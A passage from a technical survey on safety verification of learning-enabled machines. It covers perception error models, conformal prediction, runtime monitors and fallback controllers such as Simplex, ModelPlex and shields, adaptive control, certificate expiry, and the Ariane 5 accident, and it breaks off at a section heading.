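A verifier can also leave out the images and model only the perception network's errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, then counted how TaxiNet classified 11,108 images from their industrial partner. A table of such counts is called a **confusion matrix**. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of the images, and TaxiNet classified 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right.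 When the aircraft points straight ahead, the model therefore returns these three readings with probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%.

The probabilities, combined with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft, form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. This takes less than 0.1 seconds even for 30 steps.

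PRISM's calculation is reliable for the chain, but the probabilities in the chain are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours. These intervals do not cover misreadings that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images taken far to the left of the centreline led TaxiNet to place the aircraft on the right. The chain therefore gives this mistake a probability of zero, although it could make the controller steer further left and off the taxiway. Even if the 398 images are independent, they only show with 95% confidence that the mistake has a probability below 0.75%.

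The chain also draws each step's reading independently of earlier errors, so it gives a 0.9% probability that TaxiNet misreads a straight heading as left four times in a row. If a long shadow caused the first misreading, the next three images would probably show the same shadow, and the true probability could be close to 30%.

**Conformal prediction** can bound the perception error over a whole run without assuming that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs, notes the largest error in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these as the bound. The method assumes that the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, so its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. That error exceeds the bound only if it ranks in the top five, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. For N runs and an allowed failure probability α,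 the bound is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest error, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

As in conformance testing, exchangeability fails if the next run happens under different conditions. A new controller can also break exchangeability by taking the machine to states where perception works less well. Adaptive versions of the method adjust the bound during operation.

A single error bound for all states can be unnecessarily large. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the states into regions and calculate a bound for each. With seven regions, each bound can have a failure probability of 5%/7, or about 0.7%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. They then compute reachable sets as if the bounds always held. These sets contain the whole run whenever the errors stay within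 the bounds, which happens with a probability of at least 95%.

They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from rendered images, which the researchers blurred. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than with the best version of an earlier method, whose bounds vary with time instead of position. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With two or three regions, the sets were larger than with the best version of the earlier method.

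In 95.2% of the test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds. The guarantee remained valid even though the network had not been trained on blurred images, because the runs used to set the bounds were blurred in the same way as the test runs. For a real camera, the engineer would need recordings from the machine's operating conditions, with an accurate measurement of the true state in each frame.

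### Perception contracts

A **perception contract** specifies, for each true state x, the set M(x) of readings that the perception system may return. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) require a contract to have two properties. Conformance means that every actual reading under the covered conditions is in M(x). Correctness means that the controller keeps the system safe whichever reading in M(x) it receives.

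The car needs 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the contract allows distance readings to be wrong by up to 1 m, a controller that brakes once the reading falls to 7.25 m is correct, because the true distance is then at least 6.25 m. An engineer can prove this without knowing anything about the images. Researchers use data to check whether a particular network and camera conform to the contract in a given range of weather.

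Miao and colleagues use contracts in reverse to correct perception while the car is driving. Their method estimates the set of states that could have produced each reading, and the controller responds to the riskiest one. If the reading is 7 m, the car in the example would act as though the obstacle were 6 m away.

Their theorem guarantees safety if the true state is always in the estimated set and a command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the less risky ones. Hard braking may not meet the second condition if a lorry is close behind.

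They estimated the sets with a network trained on about 5,000 examples from CARLA, and tested the method there in 54 scenarios combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect readings, the car was safe in all 54. With readings from two perception networks, it was safe under clear skies but left its lane or hit the car in front in all 45 other scenarios. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and increased driving time by only 2.8% on average.

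Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to true states that fell outside the estimated sets. In separate test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, they would miss it about 26 times in a run with 300 readings, so the theorem probably did not apply to many of the successful runs either. The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the correction, one controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios and another in only six. The experiment is good evidence that acting on the riskiest plausible state helps, but it does not establish a safety guarantee for driving in fog.

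### Images that lack the necessary information

Perception can also fail because the quantity that matters for safety is not visible. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated this on hardware. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The researchers trained one safety controller in a learned simulator based on colour images, and another in a simulator that also used infrared images. Over 20 trials, the controller with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the one with only colour images failed in 85% of them.

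Overall accuracy overstated how well the colour images showed whether the wax was too hot. A classifier using features from these images was correct in 87% of test cases, but most test cases were safe. When safe and unsafe cases counted equally, its accuracy was 63%. Training with infrared data made the robot safer even when it used only a colour camera, but it also made the robot more cautious.

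### Admissibility tests for learned driving simulators

Some developers test driving software in learned simulators that generate video of the road in response to the software's commands. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that such a simulator should pass its own tests before anyone accepts its results as safety evidence. They propose five levels:

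- **L0:** The video looks realistic.
- **L1:** The simulated world responds to commands, and different commands lead to different outcomes.
- **L2:** The developer states the conditions and length of run for which the responses are valid, and the system detects and refuses inputs outside those limits.
- **L3:** When something goes wrong at or beyond the limits, the developer can determine whether the simulator or the driving software caused it.
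- **L4:** Within the limits, measured results on real roads agree with those in the simulator.

How these simulators respond to commands needs its own test because they learn mostly from recordings of human drivers, who rarely swerve or brake as hard as they can. Driving software may do both, and the simulator then has to extrapolate. Dejavu, which evaluates a new controller on an old controller's data, also needs recordings of the relevant actions.

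Oefinger and colleagues tested two simulators, Vista and Epona, on 400 short clips each. A separate network estimated the car's path in every generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested run with an average distance of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

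Vista's videos look more like real ones, but Epona follows commands better. The size of each difference is uncertain because the path estimates were off by an average of 0.77 m even on real videos, and the team obtained the two sets of videos in different ways. Two simulators cannot show how common such a reversal is, but they are enough to show that visual quality cannot replace a test of how a simulator responds to commands. The same caution applies to the similarity scores in the braking benchmark, since a small change in an image can alter the estimated distance while a large one may not.

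Braking from 25 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 3.1 seconds, and Vista stays within the 1.8 m limit for about half that time. Both simulators also responded poorly to commands to start or stop, so neither would be a good choice for testing emergency braking.

The 1.8 m test compares the generated path with the commanded path, not a real car's path, so it covers only part of L2. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order. Reaching L3 and L4 would require records of real failures and real drives to compare with simulated ones, and more computing power cannot supply those records.

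## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Most of the methods described so far evaluate a controller before deployment. With **runtime assurance**, engineers can also check the controller while it runs and take control away from it when a check fails.

The standard design is the **Simplex architecture**, for which Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a monitor checks its behavior. If the monitor finds a problem, a switch hands control to a simple verified controller, the fallback. Only the monitor, the switch and the fallback need proofs, so the main controller can be a neural network too large to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) proposes this design for vehicles and robots that use foundation models,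 the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and many new robot controllers.

### The switching condition

The fallback has to take over while it can still keep the machine safe. At each check, the monitor may leave the main controller in charge only if the fallback could do so from every state the machine might reach before the next check.

Suppose a monitor checks the braking car every T = 0.1 s, and the main controller could accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s² in between. The fallback is full braking at b = 8 m/s². The main controller may stay in charge if

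d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms add up to the furthest the car can travel before the next check, and the third is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have by then. At 10 m/s the condition requires 7.65 m, compared with 6.25 m for braking alone.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies the same design to unmanned aircraft. The designer determines the states in which each fallback keeps the aircraft safe and those in which each monitor detects misbehaviour. The system protects the aircraft only in states where both are true, and the designer must ensure that the aircraft operates only in those states. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM warns against frequent switching between controllers and against using a monitor to make up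 for a badly designed main controller. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active.

### ModelPlex

The switching condition is correct only if the car behaves as the model allows. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a monitor that checks this from the proved model.

The ModelPlex paper uses the example of a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller chooses the net flow f into the tank. The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. The ModelPlex monitor takes two consecutive measurements and checks whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second. A monitor that only checked for an overflow would raise the alarm too late.

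Answering that directly would mean solving differential equations while the machine runs. A theorem prover therefore simplifies the question in advance, and the conditions it cannot settle become the monitor:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0.

Here x is the earlier level, x⁺ the later one, f⁺ the chosen flow and t⁺ the time since the controller chose it. If the tank holds 90 litres and the controller chooses a flow of 1 litre per second, the monitor accepts only a reading of 91 litres one second later. A reading of 91.4 litres fails, perhaps because a valve is stuck. Real sensor readings would constantly fail such an exact test, so engineers include expected measurement errors and disturbances in the model before deriving the monitor. During operation, the monitor checks whether each step conforms to this model.

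The main theorem has three premises:

- Every run of the model that starts in a permitted state ends in a safe state.
- The machine's first observed state is a permitted one.
- Every pair of consecutive observed states so far has passed the monitor.

Each time a monitor check passes, the model has a run from one observed state to the next. These runs join end to end into a single run of the model. The original proof covers that run, so the latest observed state is safe.

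The theorem does not cover the next state or the time between measurements, and it assumes the measurements are exact. By the time a step fails the check, the machine may already be unsafe. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two monitors that act earlier. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces any that the model does not allow. A prediction monitor checks whether a deviation from the model, up to a stated size, could make the machine unsafe before the next check. That size is again a disturbance bound that someone has to justify for the real machine.

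### From the proof to machine code

ModelPlex formulas use exact real numbers, which processors do not. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of tools that carries the safety proof down to the program the processor runs:

1. KeYmaera X checks the model's safety proof, and ModelPlex produces the monitors. VeriPhy wraps them and a fallback around the untrusted controller.
2. Intervals of 32-bit integers replace the real numbers. Each check then returns true, false or unknown, and the program treats "unknown" as a failure.
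3. A verified compiler, CakeML, translates the program into machine code.

Each step has its own proof, and together the proofs show that the machine is in a safe state as long as the program started in a permitted state and has not reported that the plant deviated from the model. The result assumes that the sensor and motor drivers work as specified and that the untrusted controller cannot alter the monitor's memory. It also relies on some unverified software, including the arithmetic solver and about 12,000 lines of code in the cores of two theorem provers.

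Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot. It started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s. The robot could travel up to 5.5 cm in the maximum of 220 ms between decisions, so the monitor let it continue only while the obstacle was at least that far away. One of the two main controllers was deliberately faulty and sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from the obstacle. It also stopped for an obstacle that moved towards it.

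These tests show that the verified program is fast enough for a cheap robot and doesn't stop it needlessly. They are weaker evidence of safety, because the machine-code proof assumes exact sensor readings, but the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 3 cm, which is more than the remaining gap.

If the plant deviates from its model, VeriPhy reports a violation and returns control to unverified, best-effort fallback code. Bohrer and colleagues simulated such violations with hostile obstacles and large disturbances. They write that the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but a figure caption describes a collision caused by the environment.

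### A shield for a learned robot controller

A **shield** checks individual commands from the main controller and replaces only the unsafe ones. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) combined a shield with verification in a system called FEARL. A large network interprets the task and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives 11 distances from a laser scanner and chooses whether the robot turns left, turns right or drives forward.

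The safety rules forbid certain actions at certain distances, such as driving forward when the middle rays measure 20 cm or less. A verifier looks for regions of the small network's inputs where that network's actions satisfy the rules for any output of the large network. The shield is off in these regions and checks every action elsewhere.

The verifier certified 77.1% of the input domain for a physical Stretch robot, which has wheels and an arm. Corsi and colleagues ran the robot in an indoor space of about 2.5 × 1.8 m without retraining it.

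| | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached the goal | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Episodes with a collision | 0% | 27.8% |

The shielded robot completed 18 episodes without a collision, and the percentages without the shield match 11 successes and 5 collisions in another 18. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded group by chance only about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the shield prevents collisions in that room, provided the episodes were independent and equally difficult. It is weak evidence of a low collision rate, since the true rate with the shield could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The equal success rates suggest that the shield mostly turned collisions into other kinds of failure. In one simulated version, shielding reduced the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%.

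The 77.1% is a share of the input volume, not of the robot's running time. The result is also statistical, with 97.6% confidence that the network breaks the rules in at most 0.5% of the certified volume, where the shield is off.

The certificate covers only which action the network chooses for given distance readings, not how the robot then moves or whether the readings are right. When a ray returns no signal, the software assumes that the nearest obstacle is 3 m away, so an object that reflects the laser badly could look like open floor. The rays are 18° apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 cm at 20 cm from the sensor, enough to miss a thin chair leg. The rules can also leave the shield with no permitted action. If obstacles are within 20 cm on both the left and the right, the rules forbid driving forward and turning either way, and the robot has no command for reversing.

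### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters. ASTM uses this kind of system as an example of runtime assurance in which the unverified controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path, takes over when a crash is imminent, and returns control once the aircraft is flying clear of the ground.

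The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. According to AFRL, 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these. The U.S. Air Force contrasts one rescue with a 2001 crash that killed pilot Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer in a jet without the system. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the F-16 version.

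The rescues happened in real flights rather than in arranged tests. But crediting the system with a rescue requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, and a count of rescues does not include failures. The 98% describes what the system should be able to prevent, not its measured success rate.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than many fallbacks. It needs no model of why the pilot is flying towards the ground, the terrain hardly changes, and engineers know well how an F-16 responds when it pulls up. It still relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. If the GPS position is wrong, the system may not detect the danger, or may start its recovery too late.

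### When the fallback relies on the failed assumption

Suppose the car's monitor switches to full braking 8 m from the obstacle. On dry asphalt, the car stops with 1.75 m to spare. On ice, where it brakes at only 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 3 × 8), or about 7.2 m/s. The monitor switched on time and the fallback worked as intended, but both relied on the original proof's braking rate, which is wrong on ice.

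A ModelPlex monitor would detect the error after about 0.1 s of braking, when the model allows a speed of 9.2 m/s but the car is still travelling at 9.7 m/s. By then the car is 7 m from the obstacle and needs 15.7 m to stop. The monitor could not have detected the error earlier from the car's motion, because there is little evidence of how well a car can brake while it is cruising.

A faulty controller is much easier to handle than ice, which the monitor cannot remove. If the controller commands full acceleration near the obstacle, the monitor can discard the command before it reaches the motor, and the brakes still work. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* makes this distinction formally: a fallback can recover from a violation if the action behind it has had no permanent physical effect.

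A sensor error can make the monitor and the fallback controller fail together. If the distance sensor always overstates the distance by 2 m, both act too late. The readings still shrink at the expected rate, so comparing them with the car's speed does not reveal the error.

Detecting that a model is wrong therefore helps only if the machine still has a safe action that does not depend on the failed assumption. Designing the fallback for the worst plausible conditions can keep such an action available. With b = 3 m/s² in the switching condition, the car would start braking 18.7 m from the obstacle at the latest. It would then stop in time on this ice, but it would brake 11 m earlier than necessary on dry roads and still crash on ice that allows only 1 m/s². Driving more slowly also works, since a car at 6.9 m/s can stop within 8 m at 3 m/s².

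The error could also be detected sooner. Mitsch suggests recording how close a controller comes to breaking its safety conditions in simulation and comparing these margins with those on the real machine. Smaller margins on the machine could reveal a difference before any condition fails. The car could also test its brakes for 0.1 s while it is still 25 m away. If its speed fell by only 0.3 m/s, it would need 15.7 m to stop and have 24 m left, so it could keep braking and stop safely. But the test would not detect ice that began 10 m further on.

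## Machines whose dynamics change after deployment

Suppose an engineer measures a car's brakes correctly and proves that the car will stop in time. A year later, the brake pads have worn down, the boot holds 300 kg of tools, and the manufacturer has updated the brake software. The proof is still correct, but it applies to the car as it was a year ago.

How well an engineer can prepare for such changes depends largely on how fast they happen. Wear is usually slow, and past measurements may support a limit on how much the brakes can change in a day, but a burst brake hose immediately exceeds any such limit.

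Deployment can also cause the change, as when other drivers start cutting into the gaps that a cautious car leaves.

The car's surroundings may change even if the car does not. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers an unsafe region that appears after deployment, such as a new obstacle. The old barrier function does not account for that region, so the proof no longer covers the full specification. The paper recommends monitors for temporary obstacles and a one-time repair of the controller for lasting ones, because a monitor that intervenes at the same obstacle on every run wastes time.

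### Updating the range of possible parameters

Robust adaptation extends set-membership identification to machines whose dynamics change. The set of possible parameter values still shrinks with each new measurement, but it also grows with time.

Suppose the car's braking rate b is between 7 and 8 m/s² on the day of approval and can change by at most 0.1 m/s² per day. Ten days later, it could be anywhere from 6 to 9 m/s². A test stop then gives a reading of 7.2 m/s², accurate to within 0.3 m/s², which narrows the range to 6.9–7.5 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s takes 50/b metres, so the engineer uses the lowest possible value, 6.9 m/s², to calculate the new braking distance.

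| Day | Latest information | Possible b (m/s²) | Distance at which the car must brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approval | 7.0–8.0 | 7.14 m |
| 10 | No measurement since approval | 6.0–9.0 | 8.33 m |
| 10 | Test stop | 6.9–7.5 | 7.25 m |
| 11 | No further measurement | 6.8–7.6 | 7.35 m |

A car that kept using the original 7.14 m would lose its guarantee after one day.

*Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the true value always stays in such a set if the limits on noise and on the rate of change are correct. The method uses model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The plan must be safe for every value in the set, and the set grows over the planned steps because future measurements aren't available yet.

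An abrupt fault can make the method wrong without warning. Suppose b suddenly drops to 6.5 on day 11 and a test stop measures it as 6.7, which is consistent with values from 6.4 to 7.0. Intersecting that with the existing range leaves 6.8–7.0. This estimate looks precise but excludes the true value, and the car needs 7.69 m to stop instead of the 7.35 m calculated from b = 6.8.

A larger fault is easier to detect. If b drops to 4 and the reading is 4.0, the two ranges do not overlap, so the engineer knows that some assumption was false. But the car gets this reading only by braking, and if it first brakes 7.35 m from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 6.4 m/s.

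Adaptive control worked well on real machines before these guarantees became common. Neural-Fly, a drone controller from 2022, updated a few coefficients of a learned model during flight to compensate for changing wind. Its aim was accurate flight, whereas robust adaptation aims to keep the machine within stated limits while it is still learning.

*Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (Gao, Danielson and colleagues, 2025) tests robust adaptation on a satellite repair task. One robot arm had to free a jammed hinge on a mock satellite held by another arm, without pushing too hard or turning the hinge too fast. The hinge's stiffness, damping and grip position were unknown and could change. The robust adaptive controller stayed within the safe range, but a conventional controller and an ordinary adaptive one did not.

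The paper reports no repeated trials, so this result shows that the method can work on hardware but not how reliably. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model, which replaces a cosine with its value at zero deviation for grip angles up to 70° from the starting position. That value has a magnitude of 1, while the correct magnitude at 70° is 0.34, and the assumed disturbance bound has to cover the difference.

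Other methods adjust a barrier function as the parameter estimate changes. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) shrinks the safe set to allow for the largest possible error in the estimate, which can make the machine's behavior very conservative. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) links updates to the estimate to the safety margin. In simulations of a car, a wheeled robot and a drone, this recovered performance that worst-case methods lose. *Neural Barriers* (2026) uses a neural network to learn a changing model error during operation, and its safety guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

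### Adaptive conformal inference

When nobody can justify a limit on how fast the machine changes, ordinary conformal prediction doesn't help, because its error bound assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) instead adjusts the bound after every prediction.

At step t, the method chooses a bound that a share α_t of past errors exceeded. If the new error also exceeds the bound, the step counts as a miss and err_t is 1. Otherwise err_t is 0. The next level is

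α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target miss rate and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the error bound. Each step without a miss raises the level by 0.001.

The level can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the error bound becomes infinite, so no miss is possible and the level rises again. Above 1, every prediction counts as a miss and the level falls. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

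α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses).

Since the left side is limited, the average miss rate must be close to the target:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

For a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the right side is 0.91/100, or about 0.009, so the miss rate is between 9.1% and 10.9% however the machine changes.

This average allows misses to cluster. Suppose the predictions are unusually good for 900 steps. The level rises from 0.1 to about 1, which makes the error bound very tight. If the car then reaches ice, the method can miss about 110 times in a row before the level falls below 0. The miss rate over the whole period is only 11%, but at 50 steps a second the car relies on bounds that are too small for more than two seconds. Gibbs and Candès state that their long-run results provide no information about the miss rate at a single step,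 although they prove an approximate result for small, well-behaved changes.

In the original tests on share prices and election counts, the adaptive method kept its miss rate near 10%, while a fixed one sometimes missed far more often. For machines, an infinite error bound is correct but useless to the controller unless some command is safe whatever happens next.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that the standard update treats a near miss and a serious accident alike. They replace err_t with

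L_t = err_t(1 + βc_t),

where c_t is the cost of a safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 10 and the numbers above, a harmless miss still lowers the level by 0.009, but the worst violation lowers it by 0.109. In the long run, violations occur in at most a share α of steps and their average cost is at most α/β.

In a simulated MountainCar task with a target of 10%, the new cost-aware method broke the safety limit in 1.53% of steps, compared with 5.98% for the standard method. Its task score was about 7% worse. In another simulation, both methods broke the limit at first when the system's dynamics changed. The cost-aware method recovered after one violation, while the standard method had ten.

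The theory assumes that the engineer knows the largest possible prediction error and that the controller always has a command that is safe even with an error of that size. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking as an example of such a command, but on ice it can come too late.

Adaptive thresholds can also help when a new controller leads the machine into unfamiliar states. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a neural network to score the safety of each proposed command from camera images. If the score falls below a threshold, a learned backup controller takes over. The network learned from drives without this filter, so its scores were less reliable in the states that the filtered car visited. The method raises the threshold after scores prove too high.

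In 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, a simulated car with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140.1 steps in states that the network scored as unsafe. With the adaptive threshold and a 10% target, this fell to 19.9. Goals reached per run also fell, from 1.16 to 0.80, while a car with no filter reached 5.92. Both the guarantee and the count of unsafe steps rely on the network's scores, so a dangerous state that the network scores as safe does not count as a failure.

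### Certificates that expire

Bounding the risk at every step requires an assumption about how fast the risk can rise. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses such an assumption to decide when a certificate stops being valid.

Their simulated robot starts with a safety margin large enough to cover any model error. While it drives, the software tests smaller margins with a betting score like the one in Dejavu, which assumes fixed dynamics. If a margin passes, there is a high probability that, at some time during the test, the chance of a model error larger than that margin was below a limit, say 25%. The controller only needs to keep this chance below 30%, so it can use the margin until the chance might have risen by 5 percentage points.

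The software calculates an upper limit on the possible rise from the changes in the robot's state and commands since the test and an assumed limit on how fast the disturbances can change. Once the possible rise exceeds 5 points, the controller switches to another certified margin or back to the original one. New tests start at regular intervals, such as every 50 steps.

In a simulated maze, standard adaptive conformal inference exceeded the 30% limit at some point in 99.5% of runs, while the certified margins never exceeded it. But with the crudest bound on rising risk, the certificates were so rarely usable that the average margin was still 97% of the original. A more detailed calculation that used the shapes of nearby obstacles reduced the average margin to 52% of the original.

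The 30% is the risk at each step that the robot approaches the edge of its safe set faster than the rule allows, which does not necessarily mean a collision. The guarantee is weak over a whole run. One experiment used a 20% error allowance, and its proven upper limit on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100% five steps after the initial period that uses the original margin.

Certificates for products often have no such expiry rule. *SoK* (2026) describes the problem in Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Security patches often arrive faster than the scheme can reassess the product, so some owners run patched products that no longer match their certificates, and others run certified products with known weaknesses. Administrators also change settings for good reasons and forget to change them back, and nobody is responsible for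 checking whether the certificate still applies.

*Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), a proposal for software agents, lets a certificate last no longer than its earliest-expiring piece of evidence. The same rule could apply to the car. If the car always brakes at 8 m, b must be at least 6.25 m/s². After the test stop, b is at least 6.9 m/s² and can fall by 0.1 per day, so the brake evidence lasts six days. The certificate therefore also lasts six days, even if the tyre inspection is good for a month. A software update should end the certificate immediately, because the rate limit for wear does not cover new code.

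*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a less specific rule for AI agents, in which a certified score is multiplied by e^(−λt) after t days. With λ = 0.1, the score halves in about a week. Random audits, which become more likely the longer an agent goes without one, could catch faster changes. The paper describes the decay as slow at first and then accelerating, but an exponential falls fastest at the start. Setting λ for a brake would also require wear measurements, and an engineer who has those can calculate the expiry date directly.

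The same idea applies over fractions of a second when a machine relies on predictions to move between sensor readings. In *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks*, Wang (2026) calculates how long the machine can rely on a learned simulator's predictions before it must take a new reading. A calculation based only on how fast small errors grow gave a deadline about ten times too long. Measured prediction errors gave a deadline of two or three steps, and in three tests on new data the estimated upper limit on the violation rate was between 9% and 14%, below the 15% target.

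A simpler conformal method performed equally well. In a separate simulation, readings taken at regular intervals came in time for 95.7% of hazards, compared with 95.5% for readings timed by the deadlines. The deadlines are calculated from old recordings, so they may be too long if the machine changes.

### Finding a change before it causes harm

Expiry dates and growing parameter sets can prevent harm from slow wear without detecting it, because they assume the worst wear that the rate limit allows. Adaptive conformal inference responds to wear only after a prediction error, which can still be early enough if the error happens somewhere safe. For example, if a car slows less than predicted while approaching an empty junction, the error reveals its weak brakes before it meets an obstacle.

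A burst brake hose may cause no prediction error until the driver needs the brakes. A scheduled test can find the fault before then. With weekly tests, a fault that occurs at a random time stays hidden for 3.5 days on average. If the car needs an emergency stop about once every 100 days, the chance that it needs one before the test finds the fault is about 3.4%. Daily tests reduce this to about 0.5%.

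A brake test can't show how other drivers will respond to a new controller. Engineers can first release the controller to a few cars and compare the traffic around them with earlier recordings, but so few cars may not change how other people drive.

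## Accidents in which a certified system met conditions outside its assumptions

Engineers can plan to test an assumption only after they notice that the design depends on it. Accident investigators often find assumptions that nobody on the project had listed, or that people had agreed on years earlier and then stopped checking. Reports on one rocket, two landers and two types of airliner are detailed enough to trace such assumptions to their origin.

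Engineers approved these five systems through reviews, analyses, simulations and tests, and aviation authorities certified the two airliners. None of the systems had a machine-checked proof of safety, but the failures are still relevant to proofs because each involved a claim about the physical world or about people that a proof would also have had to assume.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up just over 30 seconds after lift-off. It measured its movement with two identical inertial reference units, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed below this limit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that Ariane 5 built up horizontal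 velocity five times as fast, which pushed the number over the limit and made the conversion fail.

The active unit then shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air broke it up.

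The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to help keep the computer's workload within its 80% target, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no justification for this decision in the source code and no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

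Two other decisions allowed the error to destroy the rocket. The routine aligned the units before launch and had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old Ariane 4 requirement for late countdown holds. The designers also expected computer faults to be random hardware failures, which a backup can cover, but a backup running the same software has the same design errors.

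Before the launch, engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, but with software in place of the two inertial units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the simulator could not produce precise enough test signals. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed it. Calculating the variable's range from Ariane 5's planned trajectory could also have exposed it, without any hardware.

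### Two landers that misjudged their altitude

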